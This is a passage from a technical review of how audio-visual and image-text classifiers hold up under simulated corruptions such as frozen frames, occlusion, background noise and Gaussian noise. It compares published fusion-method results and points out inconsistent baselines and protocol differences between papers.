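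Choosing frozen frames at random rarely produces long freezes. If each frame freezes independently with probability $p$, the average run of frozen frames lasts $1/(1-p)$ frames. With half the frames frozen, the average is two frames, and only about one run in 500 reaches ten. A tester who wants long faults has to set their duration directly. *Geometry of Uncertainty* (Reichlin, Pacciarelli and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots with several sensors by making each failure last 3 or 10 consecutive frames. These failures set the whole observation to zero. A separate test, called "hallucination", substitutes a plausible observation from another run, which is as hard to flag as a frozen frame and may show the wrong scene entirely.

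The effect of persistence also depends on which frames the classifier reads. A model that takes one frame per second from a ten-second clip uses 10 of its 300 frames. A fault lasting ten consecutive frames hits one of the sampled frames about a third of the time and never hits two. Ten scattered single-frame faults hit the same number of sampled frames on average, so the two tests are almost equivalent for this model. A model that reads 16 consecutive frames can lose ten of them to a single ten-frame fault, while scattered faults usually damage none or one.

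The effect of corrupted frames also depends on where in an action they occur. Zeng and colleagues study programs that find when an action starts and ends in a long video. Five black frames did the most harm near the middle of an action, so the researchers corrupt the central 1%, 5% or 10% of each action's frames. Black frames near the start or end raised the score above its value on clean video, and the researchers suspect that the programs detected them as the action's boundary. This test requires labels with start and end times.

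### Occlusion

An occlusion is an object or a patch of dirt that hides part of the view. Testers simulating one must choose its size, position and duration. Reichlin and colleagues mask 30% of the image in some tasks and 50% in others. Maharana and colleagues blend human shadows into the frame at random positions and enlarge them as severity rises. If placement is random, the same size of patch may hide the laughing baby in one clip and only the wallpaper in another.

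Work on audio-visual speech recognition, which transcribes speech from sound and lip movements, places the occluding patch over the lips. *Watch or Listen* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives a microphone or script in front of the speaker's mouth as the typical cause of occlusion. It divides a video into a random number of equal segments. In each segment, it selects a stretch of 30% to 50% of the frames and pastes a picture of an everyday object, such as a cup or a piece of fruit, at a random point on the lips. It does this with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the video clean. On average, the object covers the lips in 0.8 × 40%, or 32%, of the frames.

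The number of segments determines how long each occlusion lasts. In a 150-frame video, each occlusion lasts 15 to 25 frames with three segments and about 5 to 7 frames with ten, although the total hidden time is about the same. Hong and colleagues also add blur and Gaussian noise in stretches, each with probability 0.3.

### Background sound

Mixing recorded noise into clean audio is a valid way to simulate a noisy room, because sounds from different sources add together in the air. Once the signal-to-noise ratio is chosen, which sets the volume of the noise, most of the remaining decisions are about the noise recordings.

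Maharana and colleagues take their background sounds from Freesound, an online library, and convert them to mono at the clip's sampling rate. For each clip, the software picks one recording at random from a pool of 15 for snow, 5 for frost, 31 for underwater noise, and 8 each for spatter, wind and rain. Their noisy copy of VGGSound has 14,046 clips, so each frost recording is used in about 2,800 of them. A poor score on frost may therefore be partly due to peculiarities of those five recordings.

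Hong and colleagues use babble, many people talking at once, at signal-to-noise ratios from 15 dB down to −5 dB. Two backgrounds at the same ratio can differ in difficulty, because babble occupies the same frequencies as the voice it covers, while a siren may leave most of a laugh's frequencies clear. Background sound can also make a second label correct. If a dataset has a siren class, a "baby laughter" clip with a siren added fits both labels, but only one counts as correct.

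Some simulated sound faults remove or distort sound instead of adding it. Maharana and colleagues silence 10% to 50% of the soundtrack at random. To simulate compression, they split the sound into blocks of 1,024 values, convert each block into frequency components, and round every component to one of a fixed set of levels, with only four levels at the highest severity.

### One cause, two damaged inputs

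Rain can spot the lens and drum on the microphone at the same time. If the camera and the microphone each fail on 10% of clips, independently of each other, both fail on 1%. If one cause is behind all the failures, both fail on 10%, and on those clips neither modality can make up for the other. AVROBUSTBENCH has fifteen of these linked pairs:

| Corruption | Picture | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Normally distributed noise | White noise |
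| Impulse | Scattered extreme pixels | Scattered extreme values |
| Shot | Noise from random photon counts | Poisson noise based on the waveform |
| Speckle | Noise proportional to brightness | Noise multiplied by the waveform |
| Compression | JPEG artefacts | Coarsely rounded frequency components |
| Snow | Snowfall | Soft, airy sound |
| Frost | Frost on the lens | Rough, gritty sound |
| Spatter | Droplets | Dripping water |
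| Wind | Motion blur | Gusts |
| Rain | Bluish drops | Hard rain |
| Underwater | Blue-green tint, blur and haze | Muffled underwater noise |
| Concert | Changed brightness | Loud music |
| Smoke | Greyish haze | Alarms and sirens |
| Crowd | Human shadows | Talking and cheering |
| Interference | Randomly rotated frames | Random silences |

A single severity level sets the strength of both the video and the audio corruption in a pair. At level 1, "interference" rotates frames by up to 11 degrees and silences a tenth of the sound. At level 5, it rotates them by up to 35 degrees and silences half.

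Rain, wind and crowds are good examples of a single cause that affects both image and sound. Other pairs of faults share little beyond a name or a formula. Grain comes from the image sensor and hiss from the microphone's circuits, so one can appear without the other, and frost on a lens makes almost no noise. Even for rain, wind and crowds, the image and sound faults match only in type and strength. The software picks the wind recording at random, so a gust in the soundtrack need not coincide with any change in the blur.

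## How much accuracy do fusion classifiers lose under Gaussian noise?

Late fusion with fixed weights loses between 9 and 33 percentage points of accuracy at the strongest setting of the noise test most common in papers on robust fusion. The range is wide partly because the datasets differ and partly because two papers can report very different losses for the same method on the same data. These differences between papers are often larger than the gains they report for new methods.

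### The shared protocol

Most of these papers follow the set-up that Zhang and colleagues used in 2023 for quality-aware multimodal fusion (QMF), the dynamic method that accompanies their proof. QMF sets the weights for each sample from an estimate of how uncertain each modality's classifier is. They tested it on four datasets:

- NYU Depth V2 pairs colour photographs of indoor scenes with depth maps, which record the distance to each point. The label is the type of scene.
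- SUN RGB-D has the same two modalities and the same task.
- UPMC Food-101 pairs photographs of 101 dishes with text from the web, about 100,000 pairs in all.
- MVSA pairs pictures and text from social media posts, and the label is the sentiment. Its test set has only 519 pairs.

The classifiers train on clean data. The noisy test adds Gaussian noise to photographs and depth maps and blanks out words in text. It corrupts "50% of modalities", a phrase that doesn't specify how the corruption is distributed across samples. The noise setting ε is 0, 5 or 10. Later papers mostly drop SUN RGB-D and add CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors speaking sentences in one of six emotional tones. For CREMA-D, the noisy test also adds noise to the soundtrack.

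Each paper trains every classifier several times with different random seeds and reports the average accuracy and the worst, which is the lowest accuracy among those runs. Zhang and colleagues used ten seeds, while *Predictive Dynamic Fusion* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2024) used five. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten runs lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of five about 1.2, so Zhang and colleagues' worst scores should be slightly lower even for identical classifiers.

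### The 2023 results

The table gives average accuracies from 2023, in per cent. "Concatenation" joins the features of both encoders and trains one classifier on the result.

| Dataset and classifier | ε = 0 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU: better single sensor | 63.3 | 53.1 | 45.5 |
| NYU: other single sensor | 62.7 | 51.0 | 44.1 |
| NYU: static late fusion | 69.1 | 59.6 | 52.0 |
| NYU: QMF | 70.1 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
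| MVSA: text alone | 75.6 | 69.5 | 47.4 |
| MVSA: picture alone | 64.1 | 49.4 | 45.0 |
| MVSA: concatenation | 65.6 | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| MVSA: static late fusion | 76.9 | 63.5 | 55.2 |
| MVSA: QMF | 78.1 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| Food-101: text alone | 86.5 | 67.4 | 43.9 |
| Food-101: picture alone | 64.6 | 34.7 | 33.0 |
| Food-101: concatenation | 88.2 | 61.1 | 49.9 |
| Food-101: static late fusion | 90.7 | 68.5 | 58.0 |
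| Food-101: QMF | 92.9 | 76.0 | 62.2 |

At ε = 10, static late fusion loses 17 points on NYU, 22 on MVSA and 33 on Food-101. QMF's dynamic weights reduce these losses only to 14.5, 17 and 31 points.

The NYU rows omit sensor names because one of the paper's tables lists the higher scores under the colour camera and another lists them under the depth sensor. Cao and colleagues repeat the figures with both labellings. The two tables also differ on SUN RGB-D, where concatenation scores 45.64% at ε = 10 in one and 48.01% in the other.

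### When one modality alone does better

On MVSA at ε = 5, the text classifier scores 69.5% and static late fusion scores 63.5%. Dropping the images would therefore improve accuracy by six points, even though half of the noise budget goes to the text. Dynamic weighting does not always solve this problem. Trusted multi-view classification (TMC), an older dynamic method, scores 66.7%, also below text alone, while QMF beats text by about four points.

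At ε = 10 the order reverses, and late fusion beats text alone by almost eight points, because noise has made the text an unreliable fallback. Between ε = 5 and ε = 10, accuracy falls 22 points with text alone but only four with pictures alone. A graph of fused accuracy against ε would fall smoothly and not show this.

Concatenation does worse still, trailing text alone by ten points on clean MVSA data and staying within about 1.5 points of the image classifier at every noise level. This suggests that the model relies almost entirely on the image, its weaker input. On Food-101, concatenation beats text alone on clean data but falls six points below it at ε = 5.

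Cao and colleagues found a similar failure on CREMA-D. At ε = 5, the sound classifier scores 54.7% and late fusion scores 49.8%. At ε = 10, the sound classifier scores 43.0%, ahead of late fusion (39.2%), concatenation (41.0%) and QMF (41.6%). The comparison at ε = 10 is uncertain because the scores for the sound classifier and late fusion each have a standard deviation of about six points across the five runs.

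### One baseline, two scores

Cao and colleagues proposed a dynamic method of their own, predictive dynamic fusion (PDF). It trains a small network to predict how much probability each modality's classifier gives to the true label, and it builds the fusion weights from those predictions. To compare PDF with earlier methods on NYU, they reran the fused baselines instead of copying them. Late fusion came out far stronger than in 2023:

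| Accuracy on NYU Depth V2 (%) | ε = 0 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, 2023 | 69.1 | 59.6 | 52.0 |
| Late fusion, 2024 rerun | 70.0 | 64.4 | 60.6 |
| QMF, 2023 | 70.1 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| QMF, 2024 rerun | 69.5 | 64.1 | 60.2 |
| PDF, 2024 | 71.4 | 65.7 | 62.6 |

The late-fusion baseline's accuracy rose by 8.6 points at ε = 10. QMF's original advantage over it was 3.6 points, and PDF's is 2.0 points, or about 13 of the 654 test pairs. In the rerun on this dataset, QMF trails static late fusion slightly at all three settings.

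Neither paper explains the difference. Chance variation between seeds is too small to account for it, since the worst of the five rerun models scored 57.95%, six points above the 2023 average. A better-fitted classifier would normally score higher on clean data too, but the two papers differ by less than a point there. An error in the Gaussian noise code alone is also unlikely, because the gap is just as large with salt-and-pepper noise, at 51.5% against 41.2%.

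Two kinds of explanation remain. The papers state different training settings, and a change in training can make a classifier more tolerant of noise without raising its clean score. Alternatively, the two sets of code may differ in a step that both noise types share, such as which images they corrupt or where in the preprocessing they add the noise. Scoring both trained classifiers on the same saved copy of the noisy images would distinguish the two explanations, because the gap would remain only if training caused it.

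Cao and colleagues reran the fused models on NYU for their 2024 table but copied the single-sensor rows from the 2023 table. At ε = 10, late fusion beats the better sensor by 6.5 points in the 2023 table and by 15 in the 2024 table. If the rerun used milder noise, much of the 15-point lead would come from testing the single sensors under stronger noise than the fused model.

CREMA-D has no settled baseline either. Gong and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on negative learning, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, both report late fusion and QMF on it under the same nominal noise:

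| Accuracy on CREMA-D (%) | ε = 0 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, 2024 paper | 61.8 | 49.8 | 39.2 |
| Late fusion, 2025 paper | 68.0 | 64.3 | 52.4 |
| Late fusion, 2026 paper | 58.8 | 49.5 | 47.0 |
| QMF, 2024 paper | 63.0 | 56.1 | 41.6 |
| QMF, 2025 paper | 66.1 | 64.3 | 50.8 |
| QMF, 2026 paper | 66.9 | 58.0 | 54.2 |

At ε = 10, QMF beats late fusion by 2.4 points in the 2024 paper and 7.2 in the 2026 paper, but loses to it by 1.6 in the 2025 paper. Late fusion loses 23, 16 or 12 points between clean data and ε = 10, depending on the paper. The papers' clean scores also differ, so training must account for part of the spread. Cao and colleagues, for example, train with Adam on batches of 16, while Wei and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent on batches of 64.

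Even the strongest of these clean baselines is modest by current standards. *Diversity through Bounded Agreement* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods designed to keep one modality from dominating the other during training, which reach 67.4% to 79.4% accuracy on clean CREMA-D. A late-fusion baseline of 58.8% is easy to beat, and beating it is weak evidence for the weighting scheme.

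### Better weights or better training?

QMF differs from static late fusion in using per-sample weights and in adding a penalty to the training loss. In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty but fixed the weights. On NYU at ε = 10, this static version scored 55.44%, against 55.81% for the full method. Plain late fusion scored 52.0% in the main table, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain and the per-sample weights for about 0.4 points.

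The reruns support the same conclusion. Cao and colleagues also tested face recognition with three modalities at six noise levels, where QMF never beat static late fusion but was usually within 0.3 points of it. PDF led late fusion by 4.4 points at ε = 10. On CREMA-D with noise that varied over time, which is closer to the noise in a real room, PDF's lead shrank to 0.6 points.

Gong and colleagues ran the clearest test, because they applied the same new training method to both static and dynamic fusion. The method, negative learning, uses the more reliable modality to train the weaker one to rule out wrong labels. On NYU at ε = 10, static late fusion trained this way scores 63.8%, compared with 63.1% for PDF trained the same way and 62.6% for ordinary PDF. On CREMA-D, the static version scores higher at every noise level, by 1.8 points at ε = 10.

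On CMU-MOSEI, a collection of video clips with speech and transcripts, static late fusion scores 45.8% and PDF 42.5% at ε = 10. With negative learning, the scores rise to 55.1% and 48.6%. Dynamic fusion still scores slightly higher than static fusion on Food-101 (63.2% against 62.1%) and MVSA (63.8% against 63.0%).

Gong and colleagues suggest that the two techniques work against each other, because negative learning strengthens the weaker modality and dynamic weighting then reduces that modality's weight.

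Dynamic fusion looks best on MVSA, where QMF scores ten points higher than static late fusion at ε = 5. But that comparison rests on a single set of runs. The late-fusion scores of 76.88, 63.46 and 55.16 are identical to the hundredth in the papers of 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the later papers almost certainly copied them. Cao and colleagues say that they did. With negative learning, static late fusion reaches 74.0% at ε = 5, which eliminates QMF's lead. Nobody in this line of work has published a new run of the plain baseline on MVSA, although reruns on NYU show that its score can change substantially.

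### Results from 2026

Wei and colleagues report the highest scores so far on MVSA at ε = 5 and on CREMA-D at ε = 10. Their method trains a small network to estimate the strength of the noise from each modality's features, then corrects the fusion weights for the model's existing dependence on one modality. On MVSA it scores 80.8% on clean data, 77.9% at ε = 5 and 63.6% at ε = 10. On CREMA-D it scores 70.0%, 67.5% and 63.0%, so it loses seven points under the strongest noise. Static late fusion with negative learning had already reached 70.4% on CREMA-D at ε = 5 in 2025.

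The comparison is slightly uneven because the noise estimator was trained on Gaussian noise, the same kind used in the main test, while the 2023 MVSA baselines were trained on clean data. Wei and colleagues checked this by testing on salt noise, which was not in the estimator's training data, and their method still scored 78.3% and 64.5% on MVSA. Without the estimator, it drops to 74.6% at ε = 5, less than a percentage point above QMF.

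Accuracy on MVSA at ε = 10 has improved slowly. QMF scored 61.3% in 2023, PDF 63.1% in 2024, and PDF with negative learning 63.8% in 2025, slightly above the 2026 result. The total gain is about 2.5 points, or 13 of the 519 test pairs, while QMF's score has a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs.

Shen, Chen and Zhang (2026) changed the protocol in *Test-time Adaptive Hierarchical Co-enhanced Denoising Network for Reliable Multimodal Classification*. When they corrupt both the training and the test data at ε = 5, QMF scores 91.2% on Food-101 and PDF scores 92.2%, whereas both score about 76% in the shared protocol. The noise lowers QMF's accuracy by half a point in their protocol, compared with 17 points in the shared one.

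Training on the same noise is the obvious reason, but it may not be the only one. Shen and colleagues' classifier takes a feature vector for each modality, and in one demonstration they add the noise to such vectors. Noise with the same ε may therefore be a milder test on feature vectors than on pixels.

In the same paper, Shen and colleagues make a cleaner comparison under a harsher condition, which combines noise at ε = 5 with mismatched pairs. They create the mismatches by shuffling 10% of the samples within each modality, so a photograph may be paired with the text for another dish. On Food-101, QMF scores 71.2% when trained on this mixture and 63.6% when trained on the original data, while PDF scores 72.3% and 64.4%, respectively. Training on the corrupted data therefore adds about eight points, several times the typical gap between competing fusion methods.

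### What the mixed noise hides

Every score in the shared protocol combines results on intact and noisy inputs, but the single-modality scores let us roughly separate the two. On Food-101 at ε = 10, the image-only score is about what the classifier would get if the noise made half of the photographs unrecognisable. The text-only score fits the same pattern, since subtracting the correct answers expected from the intact half leaves an accuracy of about 1.3% on the noisy texts, which is close to guessing. At this setting the noise in effect deletes the inputs it is applied to, so the test measures how well a classifier copes with missing modalities.

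At ε = 5, the picture classifier gets about 5% of the noisy photographs right, and the text classifier gets about 48% of the noisy texts right. Raising ε to 10 therefore barely lowers picture accuracy any further, and nearly all of QMF's drop from 76.0% to 62.2% comes from blanked text rather than heavier Gaussian noise.

These figures also give a rough upper limit on the accuracy of any fusion rule. Suppose each input has an independent 50% chance of corruption. Then a quarter of the samples keep both modalities, a quarter keep only the text, a quarter keep only the image, and a quarter keep neither. A rule that always ignored corrupted inputs would score about 92.9%, 86.5%, 64.6% and 1% on these groups, respectively, for an average of 61.2%.

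Static late fusion scores 58.0%, only three points below the estimate. TMC, QMF, PDF and both versions of negative learning score between 61.4% and 63.2%, at or just above it, presumably because their encoders are slightly better than the single-modality classifiers. The ranking of methods at this setting has little to do with how well they detect noise, since there is hardly any room left for improvement.

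The same ε also lowers accuracy by different amounts on different datasets and with different noise types. By the same arithmetic, the better NYU sensor still gets about 28% of its noisy images right at ε = 10. At that ε, salt-and-pepper noise is harsher than Gaussian noise on NYU, where it lowers that sensor's overall accuracy to 38.6% instead of 45.5%. It is milder on MVSA pictures, where accuracy is 50.7% with salt-and-pepper noise and 45.0% with Gaussian noise.

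The main tables in these papers do not give accuracy for noise in only one modality, such as when a camera is failing but the microphone works. Cao and colleagues held one modality's noise fixed while raising the other's on four datasets, but they plotted the resulting weights, not the accuracy. Wei and colleagues added noise with σ = 5 to only the images in CREMA-D, where the model already depends mostly on sound, and found that existing dynamic schemes could do worse than fixed weights.

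## What do damaged video and background sound do to audio-visual classifiers?

Maharana and colleagues tested an audio-visual classifier with only its video or only its sound damaged. Their main test is harsher because it damages both modalities of every clip at once, using the fifteen linked corruptions of AVROBUSTBENCH. They scored the models as trained before trying methods that adjust a model during testing.

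### Sound and picture damaged together

Besides VGGSound, the benchmark corrupts three test sets. Kinetics-Sounds has 3,111 clips of human actions in 32 classes, and AudioSet has 16,742 clips, each of which can carry several of 527 labels. EPIC-Kitchens has 205 first-person videos of kitchen work, 7.4 minutes long on average, and the classifier has to predict the verb and the noun of each action. At severity 5, the strongest, any noise added to a soundtrack has as much power as the soundtrack.

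Three of the models learned from labelled clips. EquiAV and CAV-MAE each have one encoder for sound and one for pictures. UAVM sends the sound and then the picture through shared layers and averages the two predictions.

The other three, AudioCLIP, ImageBind and Wav2CLIP, are contrastive models. They learned to give similar features to matching items, such as a picture and its caption, and were not trained on the class labels. To classify a clip, Maharana and colleagues turned each class name into a short text, compared its features with those of the sound and those of the picture, and chose the class with the highest average similarity. This is late fusion with a fixed weight of one half on each modality, so the sound still counts for half of the score when the soundtrack is ruined.

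The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the severity-5 scores averaged over the fifteen corruptions.

| Model | VGGSound, clean | VGGSound, severity 5 | Kinetics-Sounds, clean | Kinetics-Sounds, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAVM | 65.8 | 27.4 | 78.1 | 48.1 |
| CAV-MAE | 65.5 | 35.5 | 88.1 | 58.2 |
| EquiAV | 61.9 | 33.8 | 86.0 | 63.7 |
| AudioCLIP | 26.8 | 11.1 | 51.0 | 23.6 |
| ImageBind | 28.2 | 10.2 | 52.5 | 26.8 |
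| Wav2CLIP | 24.3 | 5.0 | 52.7 | 17.3 |

On VGGSound, the contrastive models lose 16 to 19 points of accuracy and the supervised ones lose 28 to 38, but the contrastive models start from a much lower clean accuracy. ImageBind, a contrastive model, keeps 36% of its clean accuracy, while CAV-MAE, a supervised one, keeps 54%. Maharana and colleagues reworded ImageBind's class texts to mention the corruption, for example as "a noisy photo of" the class. This made almost no difference except under interference, the corruption that rotates frames and silences part of the sound.

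UAVM and CAV-MAE score about the same on clean VGGSound, but UAVM scores eight points lower when the video and sound are damaged. Maharana and colleagues attribute this gap to UAVM's design, in which the two modalities never exchange information before the final average. The two models also use different encoders and read different numbers of frames, so the design is only one possible explanation.

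On VGGSound, CAV-MAE is more accurate than EquiAV on both clean and corrupted clips. On Kinetics-Sounds, EquiAV is two points less accurate than CAV-MAE on clean clips but more than five points more accurate on corrupted ones. The recommendation to prefer EquiAV under corruption because its accuracy drops less is therefore right for Kinetics-Sounds, but wrong for VGGSound if the goal is correct answers.

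On AudioSet, UAVM's mean average precision falls from 47.6 to 31.9 and CAV-MAE's from 49.9 to 32.0. This metric measures how near the top the correct clips come when the model ranks all clips for each label. Both models keep about two thirds of their clean score, more than on VGGSound. Maharana and colleagues say this is because AudioSet's two million training clips already contain plenty of natural noise, and because a ranking measure is less sensitive to small changes in a model's scores than a count of right answers. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

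### Which corruptions cost the most

CAV-MAE's losses at severity 5, in percentage points, run from about 10 to almost 50.

| Corruption | VGGSound | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Gaussian | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Shot | 44.8 | 36.8 |
| Impulse | 41.8 | 39.3 |
| Snow | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| Speckle | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| Rain | 35.6 | 29.6 |
| Smoke | 32.6 | 40.0 |
| Underwater | 23.3 | 26.6 |
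| Frost | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| Concert | 17.9 | 21.3 |
| Crowd | 17.8 | 13.3 |
| Spatter | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| Wind | 15.3 | 19.3 |
| Interference | 10.6 | 8.7 |

Noise that affects every pixel and every moment of sound is among the most damaging corruptions, as is coarse compression. Maharana and colleagues point out that CAV-MAE learned by hiding 75% of the small squares of each input and reconstructing them from the rest. That is practice at handling missing parts, which is the kind of damage interference does when it silences half the soundtrack and leaves the other half as recorded, whereas Gaussian noise alters every square.

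The signal-to-noise ratio alone predicts little about how far scores fall. With rain, wind and crowd noise all mixed in at 0 dB, rain lowers the VGGSound score by 36 points, wind by 15 and crowd noise by 18. Hard rain covers most frequencies, like white noise, while gusts are mostly low rumble, which could explain some of the gap. The pictures also differ, so these scores cannot separate the effect of the sound from the effect of the picture.

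Crowd is also the only one of the fifteen that simulates people blocking the view. Its loss of 17.8 points on VGGSound and 13.3 on Kinetics-Sounds includes the damage from the crowd's voices, so it is an upper estimate of the loss caused by the shadows over the picture.

The corruptions rank differently for other models. Maharana and colleagues tested TIM, which uses the context before and after an action as well as the action itself, on EPIC-Kitchens. Wind (motion blur and gusts) hurts its noun recognition most, lowering accuracy from 67.3% to 41.2%, yet it is the second mildest corruption for CAV-MAE on VGGSound. An object in a cook's hand is small and easily blurred, whereas a single blurred frame may still show that someone is playing the drums. Averaged over the fifteen corruptions, TIM loses 17.9 points on nouns and 10.6 on verbs, while TBN, an older model that fuses short windows of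 sound and video, loses 21.7 and 13.6.

VideoLLaMA-2, a language model that also takes in video and sound, is less accurate than CAV-MAE on clean VGGSound, at 55.8%, and averages 33.8% over the corruptions. Compression lowers its accuracy by only 16 points, a third of CAV-MAE's drop, but shot noise lowers it by 41.

People do much better than the models. Maharana and colleagues hand-picked 30 difficult VGGSound clips at severity 5 and asked 30 volunteers to choose the right label for each from 20 options. The volunteers averaged about 89%. The models have a harder task because they choose among 309 classes, so comparing 89% with 35.5% overstates the gap. Still, the result shows that most of these clips contain enough evidence for a correct answer. A poor score at severity 5 is therefore, in most cases, a failure of the model and not a sign that the corruption has erased the content.

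### One damaged input, then both

For CAV-MAE, Maharana and colleagues also damaged the video alone and the audio alone, again at severity 5.

| CAV-MAE accuracy (%) | VGGSound | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.5 | 88.1 |
| Video damaged | 56.0 | 75.5 |
| Audio damaged | 50.5 | 81.0 |
| Both damaged | 35.5 | 58.2 |

On VGGSound, damaged video lowers classifier performance by 9.5 points and damaged audio lowers it by 15.0. Damaging both lowers it by 30.0 points, more than the 24.5-point sum of the separate losses. On Kinetics-Sounds, the separate losses are 12.6 points for video and 7.1 for audio, and the joint loss is again 30.0, about 1.5 times their sum of 19.7.

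Losing both sound and picture can cause more errors than the two separate losses added together, because some clips can be identified from either one. Suppose a model classifies 100 clips correctly, of which 20 depend on the sound, 10 depend on the picture, and 70 can be recognised from either. It will misclassify 20 without the sound, 10 without the picture, and all 100 with neither. Tests that remove only one modality don't reveal the 70 additional errors.

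Real damage is partial, so the measured excess is smaller, at 5.5 points on VGGSound and 10.2 on Kinetics-Sounds. If the clips that the model misclassifies when clean stay wrong under damage, these figures are the minimum shares of test clips that it classifies correctly under either fault alone but misclassifies when both occur. For an average corruption, that is at least 770 VGGSound clips and 320 Kinetics-Sounds clips.

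Testing the camera and the microphone separately gives too optimistic an estimate of accuracy in bad weather, which can damage both inputs at once. On Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy with both inputs damaged is 58.2%. Adding the losses from the two separate tests predicts 68.4%, and multiplying the shares of accuracy kept in each test predicts 69.4%.

Damaging only the audio hurts performance more than damaging only the video on VGGSound, but the reverse is true on Kinetics-Sounds. Maharana and colleagues explain this by the dominant modality, which is sound in VGGSound and the picture in Kinetics-Sounds. Results from one dataset would be weak evidence for this, because nobody can say whether a given level of blur is as severe as a given level of hiss. Comparing the datasets gives better evidence, because the corruptions are the same in both but which one does more harm changes. However, the two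 versions of CAV-MAE are different trained models. For Kinetics-Sounds, Maharana and colleagues kept the encoders fixed and trained only a new classifier on top.

The one-sided results show how much accuracy a fused model loses, but not whether it still beats a classifier that uses only sound or only picture, because no such classifier was scored on the same corrupted clips.

### Wind on the soundtrack, blur on the picture

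Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, come closer to that second comparison. Domain generalisation means training on some kinds of data and testing on a kind not used in training. Their dataset HAC has 3,381 clips of seven actions, such as eating and swimming, performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. They train on two of these groups, test on the third, and average the results over all three combinations.

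One study compared ordinary training, which pools the training clips, with eight specialised methods, using the same encoders for all nine. One test adds wind noise to the sound, another blurs the video as if the lens were out of focus, and two more remove a modality. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Clean | Wind on sound | No sound | Blurred video | No video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
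| Ordinary training | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 60.1 | 28.5 |
| RNA-Net | 68.8 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 60.2 | 25.9 |
| SimMMDG | 70.8 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 58.0 | 29.2 |
| MOOSA | 71.0 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 62.2 | 29.4 |
| CMRF | 69.4 | 65.1 | 66.2 | 59.4 | 32.9 |
| NEL | 67.9 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 56.8 | 24.0 |
| JAT | 69.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 27.7 |
| MBCD | 70.2 | 68.5 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 32.7 |
| GMP | 68.7 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 60.8 | 29.2 |

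Wind lowers scores by at most 4.2 points, and SimMMDG's score does not drop at all. Blur lowers scores by 8.0 to 12.8 points. These drops add to the loss from the change of domain, which is larger. A model trained on the target group itself reaches 92.8% on clean clips, about 22 points above the best method here.

Seven of the nine methods score lower with windy sound than with no sound. The differences are at most 1.5 points, and the clean scores vary by one or two points between training runs, so no single comparison proves much. But the pattern fits the other results in the table. Clean sound adds only 0.3 to 3.2 points, so removing sound lowers the score only slightly, and using bad sound can lower it further. A classifier trained on video alone reaches 66.8% on clean video, and four of the nine fused methods fall below that with windy sound.

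Keeping the blurred video, by contrast, is better than removing it. Every method scores at least 57% with blurred video, but only 24% to 33% with no video. A fusion rule that excludes any input it classifies as damaged would do well with the windy microphone here but lose about 30 points with the blurred camera.

Blur also changes the ranking. SimMMDG falls from second place to seventh and GMP climbs from eighth to third, while MOOSA stays first. SimMMDG's drop matters most because its gap to MOOSA grows from 0.1 points on clean clips to 4.2 under blur, more than the usual spread between runs. Changes in the middle of the table mean less because some of the gaps are tiny, such as the 0.01 points between ordinary training and RNA-Net under blur.

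Dong and colleagues suggest that methods designed to balance the modalities during training resist blur better, since the best ones all have a balancing component, but the evidence is thin. The most resistant method loses 8.0 points, while ordinary training, which has no balancing component, loses 8.8. CMRF, which also aims to stop one modality from dominating the other, loses 9.9.

The harm also depends on what the clips show. The same blur lowers scores by 10 to 17 points on test clips of humans and by 4 to 10 points on those of animals.

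Damage to the picture, when it is the dominant input, can severely reduce a classifier's performance even if the sound is untouched. *RobustA* (AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues, 2025) tests the detection of violent or otherwise abnormal events in video with sound. It measures average precision, which rewards ranking abnormal moments above normal ones. An existing detector, trained only on clean data, scores 78.4 on the 800 clean test videos, 58.7 when fog is added to the picture, and 52.5 when the contrast is altered.

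AlMarri and colleagues built a detector that scores each modality separately and gives less weight to any whose features differ from those of the clean training videos. Its score falls from 80.0 to 69.2 when contrast is altered. Their corruption scale, from 0% to 100%, is the share of test videos that are corrupted, not how strongly each one is corrupted. All the scores above on corrupted data are at 100%.

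### Lost frames: scattered or in one block

Blur and fog leave every video frame in place, but frames can also go missing. In *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2023), Chang, Braga and colleagues at Google varied the pattern of missing frames while keeping their number fixed. They tested programs that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements. This task is transcription, not classification, and it is scored by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken, so lower is better.

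The researchers trained on 100,000 hours of YouTube video and tested on clips with 342,507 transcribed words. In the hardest condition, they mixed in babble at 0 dB. Their ordinary audio-visual model joins sound and lip features and passes them to a conformer, a transformer with added convolution layers. It always had complete video during training. The table gives its word error rate as the researchers removed video at test time, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4.

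| Share of video lost | Every second frame | Frames at random | One continuous block | Whole clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| A quarter | – | 25.4 | 26.7–27.4 | 27.6 |
| Half | 25.9 | 26.6 | 29.1–30.0 | 30.2 |
| Three quarters | – | 29.4 | 32.1–32.7 | 32.8 |
| All | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |

The ranges for a block cover blocks at the start, middle and end of the clip. A model trained and tested on sound alone has a word error rate of 33.5, so complete video lowers the error rate by about 8.6 points at this noise level. The model keeps almost 90% of that benefit when every second frame is missing, but only 40% to 50% when the same number of frames is missing in one block. Losing a quarter of the video in a block does more harm than losing half of it in alternate frames.

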